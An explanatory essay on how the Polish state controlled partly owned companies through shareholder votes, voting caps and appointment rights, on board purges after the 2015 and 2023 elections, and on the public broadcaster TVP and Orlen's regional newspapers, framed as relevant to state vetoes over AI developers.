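# State shareholdings and democratic backsliding in Hungary, Poland and Turkey, and what they imply for a government veto over AI developers

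## How a state controls a company it only partly owns

State shareholding is a government's ownership of company shares, either directly through a ministry or through a fund, bank or other company it controls. Most countries have some. Elected governments in Hungary, Poland and Turkey used shares, state banks and state funds to replace company boards, reward allies and gain control of media and strategic industries. In the same years, they weakened courts, the press and other checks on their power, which political scientists call democratic backsliding. Voters changed the government in Poland in 2023 and in Hungary in 2026. What happened to the holdings then bears on whether a state should hold a stake in, or a veto over, a company that builds the most capable AI models, since another party will one day hold that stake or veto too.

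Law and Justice (PiS), Jarosław Kaczyński's nationalist conservative party, governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, after an earlier period in office that ended in defeat in 2007. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) has governed Turkey since late 2002. The army and the judiciary held it in check in its early terms, and Erdoğan purged tens of thousands of officials and soldiers after a failed coup in July 2016. *The Anatomy of Illiberal States* (Polyakova, Taussig and colleagues, 2019) raises the possibility that these governments studied one another. Kaczyński reportedly promised in 2011 that one day "we will have Budapest in Warsaw".

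Poland shows most clearly how state control works, because its largest state companies trade on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and publish their internal rules and shareholder votes.

### From minister to manager

A joint-stock company belongs to its shareholders, who normally have one vote per share and meet at least once a year in a general meeting. In a Polish company, the general meeting elects most or all of the supervisory board, which oversees the business and appoints the management board to run it. The articles of association, the company's constitution, set the detailed rules, and the general meeting can amend them.

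The Polish state holds its shares through the State Treasury, the legal person that owns state property, and a minister votes them. Shareholders elect the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. In Hungary and Turkey, shareholders usually vote directly for the board that runs the company.

The articles of ORLEN (2026), the Polish oil and gas group, show how quickly a minister can have a chief executive dismissed. The State Treasury may demand an extraordinary general meeting however few shares it holds, and the management board must convene one within two weeks. The meeting can remove any supervisory board member it elected, at any time, by an absolute majority of the votes cast. The new supervisory board can then dismiss the chief executive if two thirds of its members agree, so a minister whose candidates fill two thirds of the seats need not wait for the term to end. The *Articles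 of Association* of PKO Bank Polski, the largest Polish bank, impose a short delay. A newly elected supervisory board may not dismiss managers at its first meeting, and it must wait at least seven days to hold its second.

The minister cannot tell managers what to do on most matters. The minister's influence comes from having chosen the people who appointed the managers, and from the power to replace those people. Éva Ozsvald's chapter on Poland in Szanyi's *Seeking the Best Master* (2019) reports that treasury ministry employees and other state nominees made up 53% of supervisory board members in 18 companies with mixed state and private ownership.

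### Why 30% can be enough

Control depends on the votes present at the shareholder meeting, which many small shareholders do not attend. If the state holds 30% of the shares and holders of 55%, including the state, attend, the state has 54.5% of the votes present and can pass any ordinary resolution alone. More generally, a holder with a fraction *s* of the shares has a majority whenever turnout is below 2*s*, which is 60% for a 30% holder.

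When a state owns 30% of a company, the other shareholders could outvote it if they all voted together. But a pension fund with 5% would bear the cost of organising them and receive only a twentieth of any gain, so trying is rarely worthwhile.

A state that owns less than half of a company's shares may still hold a majority of the votes at a shareholder meeting, depending on turnout. The Polish state owns 31.79% of the copper producer KGHM, which gave it 51.82% of the votes at the annual meeting in June 2025, according to KGHM's *Shareholders holding at least 5% of the votes* (2025). A year later the same stake gave it only 45.04%, according to KGHM's *Shareholders holding at least 5% of the votes* (2026), because turnout had risen from about 61% to about 71% on these figures. The Treasury had proposed six candidates for the supervisory board one day before the 2026 meeting (KGHM's *Proposal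 of candidates to the Supervisory Board of the Company* (2026)), and it could not have elected them alone if all the other shareholders present had voted against them. At PKO Bank Polski in the same month, turnout was 74.95% and the state's 29.43% of the shares gave it 39.27% of the votes, according to PKO Bank Polski's *List of shareholders holding at least 5% of the number of votes* (2026).

Low turnout also helps a state that already has a majority. PGE's *Shareholders holding at least 5% of votes on the Ordinary General Meeting* (2025) reports that the state held 60.86% of all votes in PGE, an electricity company, and 75.27% of the votes present at the meeting. Polish companies generally need three quarters of the votes cast to amend their articles, a threshold also given in the Warsaw Stock Exchange's *Rules for amending the Articles of Association*. Under that rule, the state could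 have amended PGE's articles at that meeting without the support of any private shareholder.

### What the articles add

A 30% stake is not always enough for control, so governments write extra protection into the articles of association. Miążek (2023), in *Control-enhancing mechanisms in state-owned companies*, read the articles and shareholder lists of 22 Warsaw-listed companies. The state held less than half of ten and more than half of twelve. He found a right to appoint supervisory board members or their chair in 17 companies and limits on other shareholders' votes in 11. He concluded that the state keeps effective control with stakes of 27.5% to 35%. All 22 had a dominant state shareholder, but that follows from how he picked the sample. The counts are approximate, since he writes that PKO Bank Polski's articles contain no such clauses and the bank's current articles contain several.

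**Voting caps.** No ORLEN shareholder except the State Treasury and its subsidiaries may cast more than 10% of the total votes, however many shares it owns. Related shareholders count as one, so a buyer cannot avoid the cap by splitting its stake among affiliates. A shareholder that refuses to disclose such links may vote only one share.

In a hypothetical company, the state owns 30%, a rival buys 45%, and small holders with another 10% attend the shareholder meeting. Without a voting cap, the rival has 45 of 85 votes, or 53%, and controls the company. With a 10% cap that exempts the state, the rival has only 10 of 50 votes and the state has 30, or 60%, so the state has control instead. ORLEN's cap does not apply when determining whether a buyer's holding is large enough to trigger takeover obligations, so a buyer may have the duties of a large shareholder without the votes.

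PKO Bank Polski has a similar cap, which exempts holders of one class of registered shares. Those shares make up a quarter of the bank's capital, and nobody may transfer them without the Council of Ministers' permission. The cap expires if the state's stake drops below 5%.

Some companies' articles of association let the state name board members without a vote. The state can name one member at the power company Enea, according to Miążek, and one at ORLEN. At TAURON, another energy company, it can name half the supervisory board as long as it has 25% of the votes, according to the company's *Shareholder structure*. Miążek found that the state railway holding, with 33.01% of the shares in the rail freight company PKP Cargo, could appoint half the board (plus one if the number of seats was odd), choose the chair and decide how many seats there were.

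At PKO Bank Polski, the largest shareholder has the sole right to propose candidates for a number of board seats equal to 13 times its share of the capital, rounded up, with a maximum of eight. The state is the largest shareholder, with 29.43%, so it proposes candidates for four seats (3.83 rounded up). It also sets the size of the board, from five to thirteen, and picks the chair from the elected members. If it chose a board of seven, its four candidates, if elected, would be a majority. The general meeting elects the members, but if it rejects some of the state's candidates, the state may propose more.

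At the company that runs the Warsaw Stock Exchange, the state's registered shares carry two votes each, which in Miążek's figures turned 35% of the capital into 51.8% of the votes. Some companies' articles of association require very large majorities for big decisions, so a sizeable minority can block them. If the state's stake in ORLEN fell below 49%, the company would need 80% of the votes to demerge or move its registered office abroad. ORLEN's *Shareholders structure* put the stake at 49.90% in October 2025, up from 27.52% in Miążek's table. Poland also had a law on golden shares, which carry veto or appointment rights out of proportion to the capital they represent.

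**Ownership through other state companies.** Poland's ministry of state assets listed 349 companies with a state stake in 2022, 150 of them majority-owned, but Miążek argues that the state effectively controls many more, because state companies own shares in other companies. TAURON's *Shareholders* lists the Treasury with 30.06% and KGHM, a state company, with another 10.39%. If KGHM votes with the Treasury, the state controls over 40%.

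Each layer of ownership lets the state control a company with less of its own money. The insurer PZU, in which the state held 34.19% when Miążek wrote, owned 31.91% of Alior Bank and was its dominant shareholder. The state's own economic interest in Alior, the product of the two stakes, was about 11%. When PZU buys shares in a bank, nearly two thirds of the money belongs to PZU's private shareholders, and the purchase does not go through the state budget.

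Private shareholders have some defences. At ORLEN, at least two supervisory board members must be independent of the company and of any shareholder with 5% or more of the votes. At least half of these independent members must approve managers' pay, the choice of auditor and large deals with related companies. But the general meeting elects the independent members too, and the state votes there.

### Patronage and backsliding

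These means of control are not undemocratic in themselves. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) defines backsliding as "the state-led debilitation or elimination of the political institutions sustaining an existing democracy", which includes coups. The narrower sense that matters for company shares is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media or other checks by an elected government. Milan Svolik's phrase for this, which appears in *Global Challenges to Democracy*, is "the subversion of democracy by democratically elected incumbents". Such governments mostly use legal powers, and Polyakova and colleagues point out that no single step looks like a threat to democracy on its own.

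A change of directors may be only patronage, the giving of jobs to supporters, which is much older than backsliding and far more common. Miążek, drawing on earlier work by two Polish economists, notes that Polish company boards change with parliamentary elections and sometimes with a change of minister. Ozsvald writes that governments before Law and Justice also chose top managers for loyalty. Patronage wastes money and can put incompetent people in charge of refineries, but a party's supporters lose these jobs when it loses an election.

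Ownership does more serious damage when it makes the government harder to defeat or to scrutinise. A state company can buy newspapers or move its advertising from critical outlets to friendly ones, and a state bank can lend an ally the money to buy a television station. These actions do their harm before the vote, even if the next government inherits the company and its newspapers. A government can also entrench its appointees by moving shares into a body that its successor cannot control, so that they stay in place after it loses an election.

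Patronage overlaps with these uses. Ozsvald cites Marcin Walecki's research on how money flowed from Polish state companies to political parties. A party with many well-paid posts to hand out can also offer activists rewards that its rivals can't. Still, a purge of directors is weak evidence of backsliding until someone shows what the new directors did with the company.

### The case the governments made

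State ownership in Poland predates Law and Justice. Since 1990, governments of several parties had privatised large firms in stages and kept stakes in those they thought strategic, partly for the dividends, which exceeded privatisation revenue in every year from 2006 to 2009. In 2014 the treasury ministry of the liberal-leaning Civic Platform government published a list of 22 strategic companies, including PKO Bank Polski, PZU and ORLEN.

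One argument for keeping state shareholdings in Poland was security of supply. When the gas company PGNiG was partly privatised in 2005, the state kept a majority on the ground that Poland needed a reliable source of energy. ORLEN's articles oblige the company to serve the country's energy security and require the energy minister's written consent before it signs or materially changes a gas import contract. Another argument was the fear of hostile buyers, such as the Russian company Acron, which tried to take over the chemical producer Zakłady Azotowe in Tarnów in 2012. Parliament responded in July 2015, before Law and Justice took office, with a law that makes investors seek consent for large stakes in protected companies.

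Law and Justice added a broader argument about national control. Foreign owners held 60% of bank capital when the party came to power, well above the OECD average. The previous government had also worried about this. Deputy prime minister Mateusz Morawiecki's 2016 development plan called for "re-polonisation" and gave state companies a leading role in industrial growth. In 2017 PZU and a state development fund bought about a third of Bank Pekao from the Italian bank UniCredit, and the domestic share of the banking sector rose to 55%.

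The party's treasury minister, Dawid Jackiewicz, also accused its predecessors of selling energy companies irresponsibly to raise revenue. Poland's Supreme Audit Office reported that the treasury ministry had privatised several large companies, including the chemical group Ciech, without transparency and possibly too cheaply.

These arguments should not be dismissed as cover for a power grab, and the research that Ozsvald reviews does not show that state ownership is bad in itself. Christof Beuselinck and colleagues studied 4,737 listed companies in 28 European countries from 2005 to 2009 and found that state ownership raised company values during the 2008 financial crisis, but only in countries that protected investors well and had little perceived corruption. If that holds more widely, a government that increases its shareholdings while weakening courts and auditors removes the conditions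 under which state ownership has been shown to help.

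## Poland's company boards after the elections of 2015 and 2023

Law and Justice won the parliamentary election of October 2015 and formed a government in mid-November. Less than three weeks later, on 3 December, the treasury ministry announced new supervisory board members at three electricity companies, TAURON, Enea and Energa, according to bne IntelliNews' *Poland's new government ups campaign to take control at state companies* (2015). On 7 December Energa's supervisory board dismissed the chief executive, Andrzej Tersa, and his deputy, and one of its members, Roman Pionkowski, took over temporarily, bne IntelliNews reported.

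The ministry had changed the supervisors, and four days later they changed the managers. At TAURON, the ministry replaced four of the eight supervisory board members. If the state's right to name half that board already existed in 2015, it would explain why the ministry could act at once. At the gas company PGNiG, the ministry had to put its changes to an extraordinary general meeting in late December.

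Some managers left before anyone could dismiss them. Jakub Karnowski resigned as head of the railway group PKP in late November. Paweł Tamborski, a former deputy minister who ran the Warsaw Stock Exchange, quit on 3 December and reportedly refused to play "political games".

Even so, bne IntelliNews called such changes a Polish tradition. The outgoing Civic Platform government had installed TAURON's management only that November, to help carry out its plan to rescue the coal industry.

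### Board changes across the economy

Szarzec, Totleben and Piątek (2022), in *How Do Politicians Capture a State?*, looked for this tradition in board changes at about 12,000 Polish joint-stock companies from 2001 to 2017. State-owned companies changed managers and supervisors more often than private ones, and the changes followed elections. On average they peaked three months after a new government formed, and earlier on supervisory boards. We would expect this order if ministers work through the supervisors, as they did at Energa. The economists conclude that politicians had captured the companies, meaning that a group of politicians and officials controlled appointments for its own benefit.

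Totleben, Szarzec and Kardziejonek (2019), in *Rent-seeking by politicians in state-owned enterprises*, had earlier measured the gap in a narrower group of 3,525 companies, using data from the National Court Register, to which companies must report every board change. The state held a stake of more than 25% in 369 of them. The economists counted each appointment and each dismissal as one change, so replacing one person counts as two. State-owned companies averaged 0.32 changes a month and private companies 0.17, a difference of 86%. That is about four changes a year against two, or roughly two people replaced instead of one.

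The reported gap is 69% for management boards and 98% for supervisory boards. These figures match the counts of appointments alone. Including dismissals lowers them to about 67% and 94%, which does not change the conclusion.

The timing of the changes is better evidence of political influence than the average is. The monthly figure stayed between 0.07 and 0.38 in private companies. In state-owned companies it ranged from 0.10 to 1.11, and it rose above 0.6 after general elections, whichever party won.

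Totleben and colleagues also saw more changes before most elections. They suggest that outgoing parties dismissed their own people to give them severance pay, and hired others who would collect it when the next government dismissed them. They saw no such rise before the 2011 election, which Civic Platform won, and think the party probably expected to stay in power. They did not test the severance explanation against others, such as managers leaving early because they expected to lose their jobs.

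The design has other limits:

- It compares averages and does not adjust for a company's size or industry. State-owned companies cluster in energy, mining and transport, where turnover might be higher anyway, although that would not produce peaks after elections.
- The register records names and dates. It can't show whether a new director belonged to a party, was less competent than the last one, or got the job because the government had a different energy policy.
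- The 2019 sample leaves out financial companies and any company that moved between state and private ownership, so PKO Bank Polski, the insurer PZU and Bank Pekao are all missing.

In a companion paper, *Zróżnicowanie składów zarządów i rad nadzorczych polskich spółek akcyjnych*, Szarzec, Totleben and Piątek (2022) report gaps between state-owned and private companies that are small beside the 86% difference. In 6,489 companies over the same years, the average management board term was two years and three months, and it was only several days shorter in state-owned companies. Supervisory board terms were two months longer in private companies. One possible explanation is that the 2019 paper counts changes per company and not per seat, so a company with a larger board records more changes even if each member stays just as long. The 86% may therefore overstate how much less secure a seat on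 a state-owned company's board is. The peaks after elections do not depend on board size in the same way.

### Did every government do it?

Law and Justice's defenders could point out that every Polish government had replaced boards, and one of the party's critics agreed. In a 2018 interview quoted by Totleben and colleagues, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a left-wing former president, said that giving party supporters jobs in state companies disgusted him but had become a tradition. His own former party, the Democratic Left Alliance, and Civic Platform had both done it. His serious accusations were about what Law and Justice had done to public media, the Constitutional Tribunal and the courts.

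Kozarzewski (2025) writes in *Institutional Aspects of the Unfinished Privatization in Poland* that in the mid-1990s election winners began to treat seats on supervisory boards as a reward, and later seats on management boards too, and that the losers in effect accepted this.

The numbers for 2015 were nevertheless unusual. Journalists at the national daily *Rzeczpospolita* checked how quickly successive governments had replaced the chief executives of the 32 largest state companies. Kopińska (2018) reproduces their results in *Państwo i reguły zarządzania instytucjami publicznymi oraz majątkiem skarbu państwa*, an article on the running of public institutions and state companies after 2015.

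| Government | Chief executives replaced | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Left Alliance (until 2005) | 55.5% | first six months |
| Law and Justice (2005–2007) | 46.6% | first six months |
| Civic Platform, first term (2007–2011) | 56.3% | first six months |
| Civic Platform, second term (2011–2015) | 20.3% | first six months |
| Law and Justice (from 2015) | 96.9% | first five months |

The last figure is 31 of 32. Only Zbigniew Jagiełło of PKO Bank Polski kept his job, which he held from 2009 to 2021.

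Part of the jump may have an innocent explanation. Civic Platform had governed for eight years by 2015, so its successor inherited more of its appointees than it would have after a two-year term. But Law and Justice had replaced fewer than half in 2005, after four years of rule by the left. The practice was old, as the defence says, but 2015 was not an ordinary case of it.

The replacements continued after the previous government's people had gone. By April 2016 the party had replaced some of its own new chief executives, according to Emerging Europe's *Poland's state-owned enterprises need genuine reform, not more politicking*. Jackiewicz, the treasury minister who had begun the changes, lost his post in September 2016. beinsured.pl's *Changes in the running of Polish state-run companies* (2016) reported that the government was abolishing his ministry and moving its companies to the ministries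 for their industries, and that an official said more management changes were certain. The business daily *Puls Biznesu* counted more than 2,500 changes on the boards of state companies between October 2015 and January 2018.

Ordinary patronage explains much of this. In 2020, the appointments of a minister's wife, a former Law and Justice member of parliament and an uncle of President Andrzej Duda drew accusations of cronyism, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish government faces cronyism and nepotism accusations over appointments to state firms* (2020). The first two appointments did not last, but the uncle kept his seat on the board of the rail freight company.

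### Changing the law to change the people

Kopińska, an expert at the Stefan Batory Foundation in Warsaw, argues that the replacement of officials after the 2015 election differed from earlier ones in kind as well as scale. In its first year the government replaced senior civil servants, prosecutors, court presidents, education inspectors and company boards at almost the same time. Parliament often changed the rules that protected people in their posts.

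A law that took effect in January 2016 ended competitive recruitment for senior civil servants and gave the government a month in which it could let existing contracts lapse. In that month, 505 of 1,580 senior civil servants left or moved to other posts. The Civil Development Forum (FOR), a liberal think tank, estimated that laws passed in the government's first two years vacated at least 11,368 posts, about 6,773 of them managerial posts or seats on boards and similar bodies.

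The clearest example comes from the 16 regional environment funds, which are public bodies, not companies, but have supervisory and management boards. They distribute about 8 billion zloty a year in grants and loans, much of it EU money. Regional assemblies appointed five of the seven members of each supervisory board until May 2017, when an amendment ended the terms of all supervisory board members, cut the boards to five seats and let the environment minister appoint and remove members. More than 71% lost their seats.

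Before the amendment passed, 15 of the 16 regional assemblies, where Civic Platform and its ally the Polish People's Party had majorities, rewrote the funds' statutes to require supervisory boards to choose managers unanimously. Each board still had a member from the region, so the regions now held a veto. This kept the government from replacing the managers until the autumn.

In September 2017 Law and Justice's members of parliament passed a second amendment, which let a region's centrally appointed governor request a change of managers if the supervisory board did not. If the region's executive did not act within seven days, the governor could appoint the new managers himself. A few months later 11 of the 16 management boards were entirely new, and the other five kept one previous member each.

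Kopińska notes that neither amendment changed what the funds were supposed to do. The veto lasted only months because the regions had written it into statutes that a parliamentary majority could override.

Sometimes a company kept its eligibility rules and appointed someone who did not appear to meet them. The articles of the state arms group PGZ, which has more than 60 companies, required management board members to have a degree and at least five years of relevant work. In December 2015 the group's supervisory board appointed three managers who had all worked with the defence minister, Antoni Macierewicz. Journalists could find little in the record of one of them beyond local political activity, a family connection to a pharmacy and a failed candidacy in local elections. Kopińska concludes that, on the public evidence, he plainly did not meet the requirement. He lost the post ten months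 later.

### Małgorzata Sadurska at PZU

PZU, the largest Polish insurer, appointed Małgorzata Sadurska to its management board on 12 June 2017. She had been a Law and Justice member of parliament for ten years and then head of President Duda's office for almost two. *Poland's ruling party tightens grip on big state firms* (Goclowski, Reuters, 2017) reports that she had an MBA but no experience in insurance, finance or business, and describes her as one of hundreds of loyalists whom the party had brought into state companies.

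The law required three years of managerial experience. When opposition members raised this in parliament, the minister Henryk Kowalczyk cited her time as head of the supervisory board of ZUS, the state social insurance institution, which spends 200 billion zloty a year. Several news sites reported that she had chaired that board from 2007 to 2012. In reply to a freedom of information request from the Batory Foundation, ZUS said she had sat on it for less than two months, from 6 September to 2 November 2007. Kopińska concludes that she probably still satisfied the law, with nearly three years on a county executive board and almost two at the president's office. Such a rule will not stop many politicians, since most of them have held managerial posts.

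The party was open that she was there for political reasons rather than for her knowledge of insurance. Marek Suski, a Law and Justice member of parliament, said on the radio that PZU needed someone who knew the party's programme and would guarantee that the company carried it out.

PZU was useful for that programme. It helped to buy Bank Pekao and, with other state companies, financed a foundation that in September 2017 launched a publicity campaign for the government's judicial reform. PZU also sponsored a picnic organised by Tadeusz Rydzyk, a Catholic priest and ally of the party.

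Patronage begins to overlap with democratic backsliding here, because PZU, which is about two-thirds privately owned, helped pay for a campaign to persuade voters that the government should remake the courts. But Sadurska had joined its board only about three months before the campaign, and the Reuters report does not connect her to it. A government that controls a company's supervisory board can influence the company without putting a politician in every management post. PZU's chief executive, Paweł Surówka, was an experienced manager who had worked at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, and he said it was normal for a company like his to try to fit in with government economic policy.

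Kozarzewski lists other uses of state companies in these years, including Orlen's reduction of fuel prices before the 2023 election, support for loss-making mines and influence over the media, the best-known example being Orlen's purchase of regional newspapers. He credits another scholar, Sękowski, with observing that state companies became a tool for consolidating political power after 2015. Makowski, in *How to Curb Corruption in State-Owned Enterprises*, makes the same claim about both Law and Justice and Fidesz. Kozarzewski's essay synthesises other people's research, so it is better evidence for the overall pattern than for any single case. He also writes that many of Law and Justice's economic policies continued those of Civic Platform on a much larger scale.

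### Pay, party dues and company results

PZU did not disclose Sadurska's pay, but her predecessor earned just over 22,000 euros a month. Totleben and colleagues note that Polish party members with highly paid posts in companies must pay much higher party dues than other members. Part of a state company's salary bill can therefore lawfully reach the governing party. They give no sums, so it is impossible to say whether these dues matter much to party budgets. Public funding or donations may be far larger.

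Evidence on how government control affected the companies is mixed and weak. PZU's shares rose 39% between January and October 2017, while the government was tightening its control, and Reuters found no discernible effect on the price of its insurance. Energa's shares lost 30% in six months because investors feared that the company would cut its dividend and spend the money on a power station the government wanted at Ostrołęka, according to Gulf Times' *Growing government role in boardrooms hits Polish shares*. PGNiG's shares also fell after its chief executive said he was considering buying coal assets.

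Investors in Energa worried about what the government would make the company build, whoever was running it. Neither case separates the effect of new managers from other influences on the share price. Totleben and colleagues argue that post-election replacements damage companies through severance costs, lost experience and abandoned projects, and cite research that finds lower efficiency in state companies. But they did not test whether companies that replaced more managers had worse results than those that replaced fewer.

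### The pledge to dismiss everyone

Civic Coalition, the alliance around Civic Platform, made 100 specific pledges for the 2023 election. Number 68 was to dismiss every member of the supervisory and management boards of companies with a state shareholding, and then to recruit openly on competence, without regard to family or party ties. 4liberty.eu's *Privatization* reports that the coalition's agreement with its partners in November 2023 made the "depoliticisation" of state companies a priority. Donald Tusk, who had led the Civic Platform governments from 2007 to 2014, returned as prime minister in December.

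Law and Justice had also carried out the first half of the pledge, removing the previous government's appointees, in 2015. Any incoming government can say that its predecessor's appointees got their jobs through politics, so supporters of the new government could not distinguish it from Law and Justice on that basis. Law and Justice had also promised in opposition to end party control of the state. The two governments differ only if the second half of the pledge, open recruitment, happened.

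Early changes were slower after the 2023 election than after the 2015 one, according to *Rzeczpospolita*. Its index of changes at the top of major state companies stood at 100 in April 2016 and 61.4 in mid-April 2024. The dates are not quite equivalent, because the earlier government had been in office for five months and the later one for four. The index also doesn't show whether new chief executives were chosen through a competition or on informal political instruction.

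Martyna Smółka, who reported the figures in an opinion article for Emerging Europe, gives TAURON as an example of a doubtful competition. The company appointed new board members within two weeks of announcing the recruitment, well before the deadline for candidates' interviews, and some of the appointees had worked there before.

In January 2026, *State-owned enterprises*, by the Polish business outlet XYZ, examined nearly 30 major state companies. All except the airline LOT had replaced the chief executives they had under Law and Justice. LOT's supervisory board dismissed its chief executive, Michał Fijoł, in December 2024 but reinstated him three months later. The government had therefore kept the first half of its pledge almost completely, at least for chief executives.

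XYZ also counted 12 further changes of chief executive after the first round, excluding temporary appointees. That is one every two months, compared with one every 20 days in Law and Justice's first term, and XYZ calls it progress. The comparison is fair only if the 20-day figure also excludes the first round of dismissals. If it includes them, Tusk's total should include his first round too, which brings it to about 40 changes in 25 months, or one every 19 days. The samples also differ, as XYZ acknowledges. The evidence that top jobs became more secure after 2023 is therefore weaker than it looks.

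XYZ found better evidence of change in the kind of people appointed. Most of the new chief executives were experienced managers, many without direct party ties. An executive-search specialist quoted in the review said that companies increasingly used structured competitions to choose management board members, but that the owner's wishes still tended to count for more in choosing chief executives of the largest companies. Recruitment firms have a commercial interest in promoting such competitions, but the remark about chief executives is unflattering to their clients.

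The exceptions are familiar:

- A politician from the Polish People's Party, a member of the governing coalition, took over the National Food Group. He had stood for parliament in 2023. The previous head was a former Law and Justice minister.
- In 2024 journalists at Onet, a news site, found that Totalizator Sportowy, the state lottery company, had made local activists from three coalition parties its regional directors. The chief executive lost his job after the report.
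- Several managers from before 2015 returned. Dariusz Lubera, who had run TAURON from 2008 until Law and Justice came to power, became acting head of PGE in December 2025.

Turnover varied widely between companies. At Orlen and the big banks, new chief executives arrived at the start of 2024, and XYZ recorded no changes after that. Orlen was similarly stable in the previous Civic Platform period, when Jacek Krawiec ran it from 2008 until Law and Justice returned to power. PZU had three chief executives and several temporary ones in the same two years, and PGZ had four people in charge. The ministry of state assets, which took over the treasury ministry's role for most companies, had three ministers.

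PKP Cargo shows how little open recruitment protects a manager from dismissal. The rail freight company dismissed its chief executive, a former Law and Justice member of parliament, in 2024, and then went through a restructuring in which nearly 4,000 employees lost their jobs. Agnieszka Wasilewska-Semail won an open competition and took over at the start of 2025. The supervisory board removed her at the end of December without giving a reason. She may have been doing badly, and the company was in serious trouble. But a competition determines only who gets the job, and the supervisory board can still end the appointment whenever the articles allow.

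### The appointments bill

Poland 2050, a centrist party in the coalition, tried to put the second half of the pledge into law. At the end of February 2024 its members of parliament submitted a bill on the governance of companies with a state shareholding, aiming to keep people with ties to the governing parties off management boards. The bill stalled in committee because Civic Coalition and the Polish People's Party did not support it.

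In October 2025 Robert Kropiwnicki, Civic Coalition's deputy minister of state assets, called the proposal "off the rails" and said it would take control of the companies away from the government. That is an overstatement, since the state would still elect supervisory boards and could dismiss managers. But the state would no longer be free to choose managers it trusts politically, and Kropiwnicki may see that freedom as the control that matters. In January 2026 the government was still preparing its opinion on a revised draft.

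Kopińska had proposed something less strict in 2018. She wanted requirements for board members that rise with the size of the company, published records of each competition, and the same rules for subsidiaries, where party nominees were finding jobs without breaking any law. The case of the lottery company's regional directors suggests that lower-level jobs remained a problem after the change of government. Kopińska doubted that any rules would work if governments did not want to follow them, and she thought a party that had done the same in office had little moral standing to demand better from its successor.

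Others think the only lasting remedy is to sell the shares. 4liberty.eu, a liberal network, argues that disputes over party appointments will continue as long as the state owns the companies. Kozarzewski more cautiously calls for privatisation free of political influence, alongside better governance. To show the size of the problem, he cites an OECD indicator of state control over companies, on which Poland scored 4.75 out of 6 in 2023, the highest in the EU.

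Kozarzewski also explains why politicians might resist a sale. Its benefits are spread over the whole population, while the benefits of state ownership go to politicians, officials and employees, who have good reason to defend them. That gives a new governing party a motive to keep the powers it criticised in opposition. Asked about privatisation, Tusk's deputy minister of state assets, Marcin Kulasek, said there were no such plans and the treasury should keep the companies.

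## Polish public television and the regional press

Law and Justice gained influence over Polish news by changing the law to control appointments at Telewizja Polska (TVP), the public television broadcaster. It also gained influence through the state-controlled oil group Orlen, which bought Polska Press, the largest publisher of regional newspapers. Tusk's government inherited both companies. In late 2026 TVP was still in the liquidation that a minister had ordered in 2023, and Orlen still owned the newspapers.

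### TVP under Law and Justice

TVP is a joint-stock company like Orlen, but the State Treasury owns all its shares, so the minister who votes them can pass any resolution alone. Until 2015, the law gave the power to make appointments at TVP to the National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT), a five-member regulator established in the constitution, rather than the minister. Parliament and the president choose the regulator's members, so it was never free of politics, but their terms did not follow the electoral calendar.

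At the turn of 2015–16, within weeks of taking office, Law and Justice passed an amendment that bypassed the regulator and let the treasury minister appoint TVP's management and supervisory boards directly. The Council of Europe's secretary general, Thorbjørn Jagland, expressed concern, and the OSCE's representative on media freedom, Dunja Mijatović, criticised the change, according to State Media Monitor's database entry *Polish Television (TVP)* (2026). Later in 2016 parliament gave the power of appointment to a new National Media Council, three of whose five members were Law and Justice members of parliament. The party's control looked less direct than under the minister, but it could outlast the government because council members had six-year terms.

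In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the first amendment had breached the constitution by excluding the KRRiT from appointments. The governing party left its new council in charge anyway. Seven years later Tusk's government relied on that ruling.

Many journalists and newsroom managers lost their jobs, and supporters of the governing party replaced them. Under Jacek Kurski, a former Law and Justice politician, the news openly favoured the government. State funding also grew. Local experts estimated that only 8% of households paid the licence fee in 2020. In February of that year, a presidential election year, the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, approved 2 billion zloty for public media. TVP received about 60% of the money, which brought state subsidies to more than half of its budget. In November 2022 the governing party added about 800 million zloty, which opposition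 members said was meant to pay for the coming election campaign.

Observers from ODIHR, the OSCE's election office, concluded that TVP had served as a campaign vehicle for President Duda in 2020. They also found that Law and Justice had a clear advantage in the 2023 parliamentary election through its influence over state resources and public media. A study published by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung found that TVP's news gave Civic Platform far more airtime than the governing party in 2023, but most of that coverage was sharply negative. Favourable reports often repeated the themes of the government's election-day referendum, which included a question about selling state assets to foreigners.

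Law and Justice still lost power in 2023, when it won more votes than any other party but could not form a government. Szwed (2025), in *Choice Illusions*, argues that elections in Hungary and Poland had become "decidedly unfair" and that scholars too readily believed private outlets made up for a captured broadcaster, but accepts that Poland, unlike Hungary, kept a balance between pro-government and independent media. The result suggests that control of TVP was not enough to keep a party in office while viewers could easily change channel, but it doesn't show how many votes the coverage moved.

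### The takeover of December 2023

Tusk's coalition had promised to make public media impartial again, but its opponents controlled both lawful ways to do so. They controlled the National Media Council, which still appointed the boards. A new law required the signature of Duda, who opposed any change, and the coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override his veto.

The new culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, therefore treated TVP as an ordinary company with a single shareholder. On 19 December the Sejm passed a resolution, which does not have the force of law, calling for a return to legality in public media. The same day Sienkiewicz used the Treasury's rights under general company law to dismiss the boards of TVP, Polish Radio and the Polish Press Agency and appoint new ones.

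According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung study, Law and Justice members of parliament were among those who blocked Piotr Zemła, the new chair of TVP's supervisory board, when he arrived at the building. The news channel TVP Info went off the air for the first time in its history, partly because of the blockade, according to the study. A new evening bulletin, *19:30*, began on 21 December with a promise to end propaganda. On 25 December the National Media Council named its own head of TVP, Maciej Łopiński, and the ministry declared the appointment void. Duda vetoed a bill that included money for public media, and on 27 December Sienkiewicz put all three companies into liquidation, saying this would keep them operating.

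A company in liquidation normally finishes its business, pays its debts and disappears from the register, but it can keep trading until then. A liquidator runs it in place of the management board, and the sole shareholder can choose the liquidator. Sienkiewicz could therefore put his own candidate in charge of the broadcaster without closing it, whatever the National Media Council decided.

In its legal defence, the government cited the 2016 ruling and argued that if the rules that took appointments away from the KRRiT were unconstitutional, they could not stop the owner from using ordinary company law. The weakness of this argument is that the Tribunal had defended the KRRiT's role, and Sienkiewicz made the appointments himself instead of restoring it. KRRiT's *Public media still in crisis after two years of liquidation* (2025) objects that the takeover rested on a resolution and not on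 a law. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung study, which is hardly sympathetic to Law and Justice, also calls the legality and transparency of the government's actions questionable and notes criticism that the liquidation had no clear economic reason.

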